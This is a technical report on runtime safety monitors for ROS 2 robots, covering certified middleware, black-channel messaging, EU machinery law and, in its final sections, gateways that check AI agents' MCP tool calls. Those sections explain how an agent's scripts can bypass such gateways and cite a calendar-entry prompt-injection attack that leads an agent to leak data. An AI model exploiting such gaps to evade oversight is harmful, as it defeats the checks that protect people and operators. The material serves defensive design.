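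The reaction is harder to standardize. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A vehicle that stops in a fire doorway may keep the door from closing. Each process therefore needs approved ways to end early, and Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing them by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act. A shared message could carry the word "stop", but the maker and the site operator would still have to define what the vehicle does in response.

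A related gap is in recording what a monitor changed. In the forum thread *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a developer who had found no REP covering the reasons behind a robot's decisions asked whether one existed. The most concrete answer came from the developer of a small monitor now called runtime_integrity. When it changes a command, it publishes the command it received, the command it sent, and the main cause. In one example, the planner requested 0.8 m/s, and the monitor sent zero because the wheels were slipping. Another participant was less convinced of the need. He replied that tools for tracing requirements already exist and that a log file with a spreadsheet is "not wrong", but agreed that robotics needs better ways to get from what happened to why.

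### When two monitors disagree

If two monitors each cap the vehicle's speed, the lower cap should win. The order in which they run then makes no difference:

```
speed sent to the wheels = min(planner's speed, cap₁, cap₂)
```

Steering has no such minimum. The Supervisor may turn left to avoid a pallet while a second monitor commands the vehicle to stand still. In Nav2's set-up, the Collision Monitor comes last, so it can still block a command that the Supervisor has changed. The reverse order could be dangerous because the Supervisor might move a vehicle that the Collision Monitor had just stopped. According to the tutorial, if the planner keeps sending zero speeds, the Supervisor can continue to avoid obstacles that approach the stopped robot.

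Letting any monitor stop the vehicle is cautious, but false stops add up. Suppose each monitor causes a false stop on 1% of drives and the vehicle makes 200 drives a day. One monitor causes two false stops a day, and three cause about six. If the vehicle stopped only when two of the three agreed, and their errors were independent, it would make about one false stop every 17 days. But it would also ignore a danger that only one monitor can detect, such as a glass wall that shows up on sonar but not on the laser or camera.

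The vehicle also needs a rule for starting again. If one monitor stops it and another then reports a clear aisle, that report should not cancel the stop. The stop request could stand until the monitor that made it withdraws it or a person resets it. If that monitor crashes before withdrawing the request, a person would have to reset it.

ROS 2 leaves all of this to the robot's developers. A common package, twist_mux, selects among several sources of velocity commands by priority, but each robot's developers set the priorities. Access control can limit who publishes a stop request, but it doesn't rank the requests. A monitor's supplier therefore has to find out for each robot whether it will act on the monitor's requests.

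### Drafts, prototypes and personal projects

The Physical AI group is the ROS community's main effort on interfaces for learned components. OSRA, the alliance that governs ROS, presented the group at its 2025 developers' conference in Singapore. The robotics company Ekumen leads the group's interface work. According to ROS Physical AI's *Standardized Interfaces & Messages Working Group* page, this work includes standard message sets for arms, mobile robots and legged robots, recommended topic names and node layouts, and formats for a trained policy's inputs and outputs. The group also wants a standard way to describe a task with its conditions, goals and measures of success.

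Much of this would help a monitor supplier. Recommended topic names would shorten installation, and a policy format could give whole chunks of planned actions to the failure detectors that need them. A monitor could compare a robot's progress with a task description. But neither the scope nor the listed milestones include a verdict message or an arbitration rule.

In August 2026, Cipollone, Castro and colleagues published a list of what they think ROS still lacks for robots that run learned policies. It includes moving large blocks of data between processes with little overhead, describing robots in formats that AI tools can use, and running a network fast enough for a control loop. On safety, they think ROS needs to combine planning with real-time control to "safely track and validate actions coming from learned policies".

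The group's plans could also make monitoring harder. For speed, developers may run a policy inside ros2_control, the framework that connects controllers to motors. Cipollone and colleagues describe small policies that run 100 to 1,000 times a second. If such a policy passes its output directly to the next controller in the same process, the commands may not appear on any topic, and a monitor that relies on topics would miss them. The check would then have to be written as a ros2_control component and run inside the control loop.

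The group's two numbered proposals, REP-0157 on message memory layouts and REP-0158 on descriptions of scenes, were still drafts in August.

In a different approach, the Open Source Safety Consortium plans to publish safety evidence alongside open-source code, including hazard analyses, tests, assumptions and known gaps. Another team could then spend its time on what the original developers missed. A developer announced the consortium in *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a September 2026 post on the ROS forum, with Polymath Robotics as a founding member.

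The consortium's first example is a wireless stop button. According to OSHWA's *Protective Stop* (2026), a remote unit reads the physical switch through two independent channels and sends an encrypted heartbeat ten times a second. A program on the machine, available as a ROS 2 node, stops the robot if the heartbeat carries a stop command or fails to arrive. The entry comes from a register of open-source hardware, which certifies that the design is open. The stop button has no safety certification yet, although Polymath already uses it.

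As of late 2026, the work on interfaces, safety messages and evidence stands as follows:

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| OMG's DDS and wire protocol | Adopted standards |
| ISO 21423 | Adopted standard without safety requirements |
| VDA 5050, version 3.0.0 | Published industry specification |
| REP-0157 and REP-0158 | Drafts |
| The consortium's stop button | Uncertified prototype with a draft safety case |
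| runtime_integrity | One developer's project |
| Kyvern, which signs records of decisions | One developer's project, with its code private for a time |
| Sentinel Ledger, which records each command before passing it on | One developer's project, tested on a simulated conveyor and not yet a ROS 2 node |
| Quaill, which checks from recordings who was in control | One developer's project, tested with a fake robot |

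### What a standard for monitors should fix

The commercial case for a standard is that it reduces the number of adaptations needed. Five suppliers selling monitors for 20 robot models would otherwise need up to 100. With a shared interface, each monitor and each robot needs only one, for a total of 25. Buyers could also change suppliers without rewiring the robot, and a laboratory could run competing monitors on the same recordings to compare their false alarms. Lower installation costs would also improve safety by encouraging the use of outside monitors, which are less likely to be built on the robot maker's mistaken assumptions.

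However, the limits a monitor enforces depend heavily on the machine and the floor. The two-metre rule suits a vehicle that brakes at 1.5 m/s². If a heavy load and a wet floor halve the braking, the vehicle needs 1.5 metres to stop from full speed. It also travels roughly 40 centimetres before braking begins, which leaves a margin of only 10 centimetres. A vehicle driving at 2 m/s on the same wet floor would need 2.7 metres for braking alone. A standard limit strict enough for that vehicle would make most others uselessly slow.

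Standards bodies and developers have accepted this dependence. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the latest American standard for industrial mobile robots covers the duties of the companies that operate them day to day. The consortium's founder likewise says that a haul truck that reuses shared evidence still needs its own braking analysis and validation at the mine.

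This is a good argument against standard limits, but a weak one against standard formats. For industrial cameras, the OPC Foundation's *System States and Conditions for the Vision System* leaves the kinds of error undefined because they differ so much between applications. It standardizes how error messages are structured and how they relate to the system's state, so that a program with no knowledge of the application can still get basic information about the system. A standard for robot monitors could likewise define the fields for a rule, a time limit and a requested reaction, and let the maker and the site operator supply the values.

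Those values also need to be stored where a monitor can read them. The Physical AI group's planned robot description would be a natural place, since it is supposed to add data to the usual model of a robot's parts and joints. For the warehouse vehicle, the most useful addition would be its guaranteed braking rate for each load and floor type, which the group's page does not mention.

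## Certified middleware and safety channels outside ROS 2

The maker of the warehouse vehicle has to justify relying on a supplier's monitor to protect people, even if the monitor fits the vehicle and uses the right braking rate. The usual evidence is a certificate under a functional-safety standard. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly.

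### What a functional-safety certificate covers

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, while ISO 26262 has its own four, ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest). For a function in constant use, SIL 3 allows less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would have one dangerous failure about every 14 months.

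This rate applies to random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. The standards therefore prescribe how developers write software, with traceable requirements, reviews and thorough tests. A certificate for software confirms that its developers used the methods the level requires, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails.

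A middleware supplier doesn't know which machines its customers will build. ISO 26262 lets it develop its product as a "safety element out of context", and the chipmaker Renesas names middleware as a typical example. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the finished machine. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists safety levels and timing constraints among these assumptions. The customer must then show that they hold in the machine it builds.

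Suppose a middleware supplier's certificate is based on the assumption that the operating system runs the middleware at least every 10 milliseconds. If the warehouse vehicle's maker installs the middleware on an ordinary Linux computer that sometimes pauses it for half a second, the certificate is still genuine, but the maker can't use it to argue that the vehicle is safe.

### Safe DDS, Apex.Grace and RTI Connext

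eProsima, which makes ROS 2's default transport, also offers Safe DDS, a separate implementation for safety-critical systems. According to eProsima's *Safe DDS Achieves ISO 26262 ASIL D Certification*, the certificate covers the whole software stack and not just its programming interface. The company suggests using Safe DDS for safety-critical modules and ordinary ROS 2 for the rest, since the two can exchange messages. eProsima has since renewed the certificate for version 3.0, which can listen on several channels at once in case one fails. A RealSense depth camera already uses Safe DDS.

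Apex.Grace replaces more of the stack. Its maker, Apex.AI, describes it on the Open Source Robotics Alliance website as a fork of ROS 2 with real-time behaviour and ASIL D certification. A fork is a copy that another team develops separately, so a monitor's supplier would have to test against it as one more platform.

Flaherty reports in *First DDS provider to meet all major automotive software standards* that Connext Drive, RTI's product for cars, has ISO 26262 "process" certification, which concerns how a company develops software. RTI also has IEC 61508 certification at SIL 3 for industrial automation. These certificates may not cover the Connext package that a ROS 2 robot already uses, so a buyer should check which product and version each one covers.

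None of these certificates covers whether a message's content is correct. If the detector misses a person in the aisle, Safe DDS will still deliver its empty list intact and on time. The certificates do not cover the monitor either, so its rule, its code, the computer it runs on and the sensors it relies on all need their own evidence. ISO 26262 is a standard for road vehicles, so the maker of a warehouse vehicle would also have to explain why evidence under it is adequate for an industrial machine.

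### The black channel

Engineers can also leave the middleware uncertified and treat it as a black channel, a path they assume is unreliable. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transport may corrupt, lose, delay, duplicate or reorder data, and that safety depends entirely on checks at the two endpoints. ROS 2, DDS and a wireless link could all lie between those endpoints without being certified.

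On the warehouse vehicle, the monitor could be one endpoint and a separate brake controller the other. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor would send permission to keep moving:

```
sender    which monitor sent the message
counter   one higher than in the previous message
time      when the monitor completed its check
limit     highest speed allowed, in m/s
checksum  a number calculated from all the fields above
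```

For each message, the brake controller would do the following:

1. Recalculate the checksum, and discard the message if the result differs.
2. Discard the message if it comes from the wrong sender or its counter is not higher than the last one accepted.
3. Discard the message if its time is more than 60 milliseconds ago.
4. Accept the speed limit. Brake if 120 milliseconds pass after the time in the last accepted message.

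The brake controller brakes when permission is missing because a "stop" message could get lost like any other. The open-source Protective Stop uses its heartbeat in the same way. If the monitor crashes at full speed, the vehicle travels at most 18 centimetres before it brakes. This calculation requires synchronized clocks. The monitor must also raise the counter only after it has evaluated its rule, so that permission stops if the check hangs.

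Jiao, a robot architecture from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company OpenMind, uses a 32-bit checksum. A randomly scrambled message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing, so even if interference scrambled all 20 messages a second, one would pass about every seven years. But an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. Stopping such an attack requires cryptographic keys like those in DDS Security.

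Yen and colleagues assign a response to each kind of fault, depending on whether it passes or persists:

| Fault | Check that catches it | Response to a brief fault | Response to a persistent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Checksum | Discard and retry | Safe stop |
| Repeated or reordered messages | Sequence number | Discard | Reduced operation |
| Late or stale data | Timestamp | Reduced operation | Safe stop |
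| Lost messages | Timeout on the heartbeat | Retry | Override by separate hardware control |

Their table has no row for a message from the wrong sender. This omission matters less in Jiao, where messages travel through fixed regions of memory, than on a ROS 2 topic that any node may publish to.

The black channel guarantees that the receiver detects a missing message, but it doesn't guarantee delivery, so a poor network causes unnecessary stops. Suppose the network loses one message in 1,000, and each loss is independent. With a 75-millisecond timeout, every lost message would stop the vehicle, causing about 72 stops an hour. With a 120-millisecond timeout, the vehicle would stop only after two losses in a row, about once every 14 hours. Losses on a wireless link often come in bursts, so that interval would probably be shorter in practice.

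### How PROFIsafe standardizes this

Factories have used this method for years. PROFIsafe carries safety messages between a controller and devices such as light curtains and motor drives, over the same network as ordinary data. Each message's checksum covers a running number and the identity of the connection as well as the data, so a repeated or misdirected message fails the check. Each end has a watchdog timer, and if it runs out, the device switches to preset safe values, which would normally stop a drive. CIP Safety is a similar protocol for another family of industrial networks.

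PROFIsafe fixes the message format, the checks and the reaction to a fault, so a controller from one company can work with a drive from another. ROS 2 has no equivalent. To send the permission message described above on a ROS 2 topic, a developer has to design it, write both endpoints and persuade an assessor that the checks are adequate. Like certified middleware, though, PROFIsafe does not check whether the sensor readings it delivers are correct.

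### Jiao: a separate cell for the brakes

The permission message helps only if a planner that fails cannot also disable the brake controller. One solution is a separate computer. Jiao instead divides one chip with Jailhouse, a hypervisor that gives each partition its own processor cores, memory and devices when the system starts. It has three partitions:

- Linux and ROS 2 run in the first, together with perception and the user's applications.
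- The second controls the motors in real time.
- The third, the Safe IO Cell, controls the electrical lines that enable the motors, release the brakes and trigger the emergency stop.

The Safe IO Cell monitors heartbeats and checks commanded values against preset limits. If a heartbeat stops, the cell can disable the motors or engage the brakes, regardless of what the other two partitions are sending. An operator has to acknowledge the fault before the robot can move again.

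The design also addresses changes that customers make after delivery, often to force limits and motor-control settings that strongly affect safety. In Jiao, an application sends such a change through an interface that resembles ROS parameters. The real-time partition checks the change and either applies it all at once or keeps the last good values. This protects better than an ordinary ROS 2 parameter, which any program with access can overwrite. However, the application declares the allowed range, so a careless developer could make it too wide. The Safe IO Cell's own limits would then have to catch the error.

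Yen and colleagues tested how steadily the controller of a six-jointed robot arm kept to its cycle of one millisecond, first with perception and other software running alongside and then with the partitions in place. They recorded network traffic for ten minutes in each case. Jitter is the difference between a cycle's length and the median length:

| Measure | Without partitions | With partitions |
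|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of jitter | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99% of cycles within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Worst case | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | None |
| Missed cycles | None | None |

The partitions made the timing steadier, which helps an arm that has to coordinate several joints. The gain is negligible for the warehouse vehicle, which moves only half a millimetre in 321.5 microseconds. The executor delays in the vehicle's monitor were hundreds of times longer than that. Ten minutes of measurements cannot establish the worst case over years of use.

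The test provides little evidence about the safety functions. Yen and colleagues left fault injection to future work, so they have not shown that the checks catch corrupted or stale messages, or how quickly the Safe IO Cell cuts the motors when the other partitions fail. The three partitions share a chip, so a fault in its power supply or in the hypervisor could affect them all. The layer that checks messages follows patterns from IEC 61508 but is not certified.

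The paper's risk table also rates vision and neural-network inference as having low safety impact, although another part of the paper traces a hazard from a corrupted network output to the motors. If a vehicle slows down for people only when its detector reports them, the detector has a high safety impact. The Safe IO Cell would not catch a missed person, because 1.5 m/s is within its limits.

### Safe-ROS: proving that a robot asks to stop

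In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tried to prove that a monitor's logic was correct. Their robot, an AgileX Scout Mini, is a small four-wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear sites. It ran ROS Noetic, the last release of the original ROS. The rule required the robot to stop immediately when an obstacle came within 5 centimetres.

The monitor consists of an agent, which is a small program running outside ROS, and a ROS node in the command path. The agent gets the laser scans through a bridge. If the shortest distance is below 5 centimetres, it records the belief "too close" and publishes a stop signal. The node normally forwards the planner's velocities, but replaces them with zeros when it receives that signal.

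The researchers used FRET, the NASA tool for formal requirements, to turn the rule into logic:

```
G (too_close → F stopped)
```

The researchers then used a model checker to explore all possible runs of the agent, and confirmed that whenever the agent believed it was too close, it eventually believed it had stopped. With a second tool, Dafny, they proved that a model of the ROS node outputs only zeros while a stop is in force and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

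These proofs establish less than the original rule requires. F means "eventually", so a robot that stops after an hour would satisfy the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the model checker cannot express a time limit. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the signal, without checking the wheels, so if the signal got lost in the bridge, the agent would still believe that the robot had stopped. The Dafny proof applies to a model, not to the Python node that the robot runs.

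The operating system, the laser's processing and ROS itself remain unverified. The agent shares its laser and computer with the navigation software it supervises, although the researchers want the agent to have its own in a final version. If the agent crashes before sending a stop signal, the node keeps forwarding commands. A permission message with a timeout would prevent this.

In simulation, the agent often had to stop the robot, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep away from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path and it stopped every time, but they don't report the number of trials. A 5-centimetre threshold also suits only a slow robot. With the warehouse vehicle's brakes and no delay, a robot must be moving slower than 0.39 m/s to stop within that distance.

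### What robot standards and EU law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robot arms, makes the requirements for individual safety functions more explicit. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks such as the warehouse vehicle, requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A maker can count a ROS 2 monitor towards that level only if everything the monitor depends on also reaches it.

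Vehicle makers therefore usually connect a certified laser scanner directly to a safety controller that can apply the brakes. A ROS 2 monitor can still help by slowing the vehicle early. If it slows the warehouse vehicle to 0.3 m/s when someone is two metres away, the vehicle needs only 3 centimetres to brake, so the scanner seldom has to force an emergency stop. The scanner still protects people if the monitor fails.

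In Europe, the legal basis is about to change. The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which both apply. Several of its requirements bear directly on monitors:

- Neither a fault in the control system nor a lost network connection may lead to a hazardous situation.
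- The maker sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and makers must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.
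- Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders.

The last requirement rules out a monitor on a remote server as the vehicle's only protection.

The regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, so a company that sells a monitor for that purpose takes on a manufacturer's duties. A monitor that uses machine learning may also need an outside assessment. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that need one, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not define that term, so a detector's maker cannot yet be sure that the category excludes it, even if its weights never change after delivery. A monitor with a fixed, hand-written rule avoids this uncertainty.

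The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for machines that use AI in a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 by exempting machinery from most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

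| Date | What applies to the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with added requirements for high-risk AI |

The Omnibus also redefines "safety component" as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A detector that triggers emergency braking clearly counts, but one that only helps the planner choose efficient routes may not count if a separate scanner stops the vehicle whenever the detector is wrong. This definition gives makers a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned modules out of the safety function.

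Trade-union leaders have criticized the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that voluntary standards cannot replace legal protection during the two-year wait. EUROGIP (2026), in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, describes the aim as reorganizing the obligations rather than removing them, but agrees that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

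The Machinery Regulation partly addresses the complaint about records by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year. But the data serves only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it, so the forklift driver would have no right to it under this rule.

Makers also have little official guidance on these points. The Commission has released a provisional chapter on control systems and protection against tampering, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In October 2026, its editors still had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the part on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

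### Robots that cannot simply stop

The brake controller, Jiao's Safe IO Cell and the Safe-ROS agent all rely on stopping as the safe response. Benjumea and colleagues warn that a robot is not automatically safe once it has stopped, for instance if it is near a hazard. For other machines, cutting the power is itself the danger:

| Machine | What happens if the motors lose power | What must keep working until the machine is safe |
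|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle on a level floor | Spring-loaded brakes hold it | Nothing |
| Arm holding a box by suction | Brakes hold the arm, but the box may fall if the pump stops too | The vacuum supply |
| Walking robot | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Balance control, until it has sat down |
| Drone at a height of 30 metres | It falls | Flight control, for 20 seconds if it descends at 1.5 m/s |

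The Machinery Regulation allows for such cases. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine does not need one if it would not reduce the risk. A machine must not drop anything it holds when the power fails. If a stop has to leave the motors powered, the control system must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. A remote supervisor may also move an autonomous machine to a safe position instead of stopping it where it is.

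A safe state that depends on working motors is much harder to certify. An assessor can concentrate on a scanner, a simple controller and the brakes for the warehouse vehicle, but the evidence for the drone also has to cover the flight controller, its position sensors, the motors and the battery. The drone's monitor must trigger a landing while the battery still holds enough energy for those 20 seconds.

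## Applying the design to AI agents that call tools

The warehouse vehicle may get its instructions from an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task. The agent could look up an order in a database, send the vehicle to shelf 14 and email the customer. For each action it calls a tool, a function that other software provides. These calls are structured messages between programs, so a separate program can check them much as an intercepting monitor checks velocity commands.

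### Tool calls as messages

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency says MCP has become the de facto standard in its security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

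The application that runs the model contains a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client, which connects to servers that offer tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, the client requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input schema, which defines the arguments. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

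A server for the warehouse vehicle could offer this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "drive_to_shelf",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "shelf": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 60,
                "x-mcp-header": "Shelf"},
      "max_speed": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.1, "maximum": 1.5}
    },
    "required": ["shelf", "max_speed"]
  }
}
```

MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, so a call for shelf 140 should fail before the vehicle receives a goal. ROS 2 does not range-check message fields.

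A tool's definition can also include hints, such as that the tool only reads data or may destroy something. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the protocol's maintainers, says these hints "aren't enforcement". A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so clients must distrust the hints unless they trust the server.

Other protections are only recommended. A person should be able to refuse any call, but an application can leave this out. Authorization is also optional. The NSA guidance quotes a warning from the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

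### A gateway in the message path

A gateway is a program between clients and servers that can forward a call, reject it or hold it for approval. Clients connect to the gateway's address instead of the server's, just as the vehicle's planner publishes on cmd_vel_mon instead of cmd_vel.

The MCP version of 28 July 2026 made gateways easier to build. Every call over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, must now repeat the method and the tool's name in headers, which are labelled lines at the top of the request:

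```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: drive_to_shelf
Mcp-Param-Shelf: 14
```

The third line appears because the tool's schema marks `shelf` for copying. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page, developers can mark whole numbers, text and true-or-false values this way, but not decimals. A gateway that limits `max_speed` must therefore read the request body, unless the developer expresses the speed in whole millimetres per second.

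Checking headers is safe only if they match the body. Otherwise a client could put `drive_to_shelf` in the header and a forbidden tool in the body. The new version requires servers to reject such a mismatch. Older versions have no such rule, so the same page advises gateways that rely on the copied headers to reject requests that use an older version.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification requires each tool call to go through interception, rate limiting and approval. Any component that encounters an error must refuse the call, much as the wheel controller brakes when commands stop arriving. In May 2026, the NSA described security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them.

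Rules that span several calls are harder to enforce. Suppose the warehouse forbids an agent from emailing outside addresses after it has read customer records. The gateway has to know which calls belong to the same task, but the July version of the protocol removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The gateway can group calls by the user's login, though one user may run several agents. It can also use tracing identifiers, which MCP now has naming conventions for, but the client supplies these and could leave them out.

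### From a request to the wheels

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to fetch the box for an order, and the order database lists shelf 14. The call could reach the wheels as follows:

1. The model chooses `drive_to_shelf`, and the client sends the call to the gateway with shelf 14 and a top speed of 1.0 m/s.
2. The gateway checks that this agent may use the tool. It then looks in the order database itself for an open order on shelf 14. If the model had chosen shelf 41 by mistake, the gateway would reject the call here.
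3. The MCP server validates the arguments and looks up the shelf's coordinates. If the route needs a person's approval, the server replies that it requires more input. The client obtains the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached.
4. The server acts as a ROS 2 action client and submits a navigation goal. A monitor for actions can check this goal too.
5. The navigation software accepts the goal, and the planner sends velocity commands through the vehicle's intercepting monitor, which slows it near people.
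6. The navigation software reports that the vehicle has arrived, and the server returns this to the agent as the tool's result.

For a 20-metre drive at 1.0 m/s, the gateway makes one decision and the vehicle's monitor makes about 400. The warehouse needs both because the gateway can compare the shelf with the order but has no current information about people in the aisle, while the monitor has that information but cannot make that comparison.

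The server's developer has to add code to stop the drive when the client cancels a call. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the connection. MCP requires the server to treat this as a cancellation but only recommends that it stop the work as soon as practical. The vehicle will keep driving unless the added code converts the closed connection into a ROS 2 cancellation request.

The server cannot distinguish a dropped Wi-Fi link from a deliberate cancellation, so after a drop the client must send a new request to finish the job. Repeating `drive_to_shelf` is harmless because the destination stays the same. If the tool were "drive forward two metres" and only the reply had been lost, repeating the call would make the vehicle travel four metres in total. The NSA notes that MCP does not ensure that repeated calls are harmless. The server could require a job number with each call and ignore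 repeats. For long jobs, an MCP extension lets the server return a task identifier that the client uses to request updates, so the job need not depend on one open connection.

A gateway also depends on the agent calling named tools. Lee, Chae and Park (2026) note in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* that checks on named capabilities miss learned policies that output continuous movements without calling any. They propose adding a check to ROS 2's publish function, which every node uses to send messages on topics. A file would declare the policy's allowed outputs, such as forward speeds from 0 to 1.5 m/s, along with its computing time and a fallback controller.

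This proposal is untested, and Lee and colleagues leave open how much delay the check would add to a policy that publishes 1,000 times a second. The speed range in the example is fixed, so the check would allow 1.5 m/s even next to a person. The check would also run in the same process as the policy, so a memory error could disable both.

Developers are already connecting language models to ROS 2 robots. The Physical AI SIG's *Embodied Agentic AI Working Group* aims to develop standards for models that use navigation packages and learned policies as tools, but its roadmap is still empty. In the forum thread *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer describes a layer called xZane that checks each action a model proposes against the device's declared capabilities. The developer tested it with several models on a ROS 2 robot, a television and a robot vacuum. The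 device's own safety function runs beneath xZane, independently of the model.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that Anthropic released a research preview of a standard for agents that operate physical equipment on 27 August 2026. The specification is not public. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard*, the standard defines a common driver with simple commands such as "read" and "write", and a way for agents and devices to find each other on a network.

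The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits "will be enforced". The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples. The standard therefore provides for checks, but the announcement does not specify which component enforces the limits or how the device responds to a command that exceeds them.

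The location of that component matters because agents can control a device through MCP, from a command line or with code files, and an MCP gateway covers only the first. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a script that performed the whole alignment as a single command. A gateway could check the command that starts such a script but not the steps inside it. A limit in the driver or the device would apply to each step, however the agent sent it.

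Users can write the device information in ordinary language or let an agent interview them about their equipment. If an agent helps write a limit that will later apply to its own actions, a person should check that limit against the manufacturer's manual.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. When foam in protein samples caused errors, Claude mistook them for software bugs until researchers at the drug company Genentech guided it to the real cause. Anthropic plans to build more safety evaluations with its partners before making the standard open source.

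Robotics developers have discussed how the standard would fit with ROS 2. In the thread *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, the maintainer of a robot language called URML describes the standard as a driver layer and argues for a separate check of the whole plan, which could reject it before the robot moves. Otherwise, if the fifth step breaks a device limit, the robot will already have carried out the first four.

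Another developer replied that a check on text must be tested by observing the robot's movements. In that developer's simulations, three kinds of attack on a learned policy never succeeded in 50 tries, but a different kind did. The true success rate of those three could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The developer has run no trials on real robots, and both posters were presenting their own tools.

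### Five assumptions compared

A monitor on a robot relies on five assumptions: actions pass through a channel it can observe, each message shows what effect it will have, the monitor reaches a verdict before the action takes effect, a safe state exists, and the monitor fails independently of the module it checks.

Commands are easier to check on a robot than on an AI agent that can run code. All of the vehicle's driving commands must reach the motors through a few physical connections, which the maker can guard even if a program bypasses the ROS 2 topics. An agent's actions don't all have to pass through a few points that can be guarded. After one approved call to run a script, the script can delete files or contact other computers without making another tool call. MCP servers can also run on the client's own computer without using HTTP, so a network gateway misses calls to them. The NSA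 recommends isolating tools through the operating system and filtering outgoing traffic.

A monitor can predict some effects of a message from its contents, but not others. A command of 1.0 m/s moves the vehicle about 5 centimetres before the next command, whatever the planner's purpose. The effect of a tool call is harder to predict because it depends on other tools and on data the agent has read. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe an attack that used a calendar entry with hidden instructions, a calendar server and a tool for running code. More generally, an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted text and can send messages out may leak the data even if each call looks ordinary.

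Tool calls reveal goals better than motor commands. If an agent calls a grasping tool with the argument "juice" when the order was for milk, a gateway can detect the error at once, while a monitor that receives only the arm's movements may not.

Holding an agent's tool call for half a second usually does no harm, whereas the same delay makes a velocity command out of date. A tool call can even wait hours for a person to respond. *Non-Blocking Human-in-the-Loop Agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains how the July version of MCP allows this without a long-lived connection to the server. The database company Supabase welcomed the feature as a way to get confirmation before a query deletes data. The server should check the situation again after a long wait, since someone may have changed the data or blocked the aisle.

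The vehicle has one safe state for every job, standing still with its brakes on. An agent's safe state depends on its task. If it was only reading files, refusing its next call is enough. If it was moving stock records between databases, stopping it partway may leave both databases incomplete. Programs it has started may keep running, as an accepted ROS 2 goal does, and it cannot recall an email it has sent. A wheeled robot is therefore easier to stop safely than most agents, but a drone in flight is harder.

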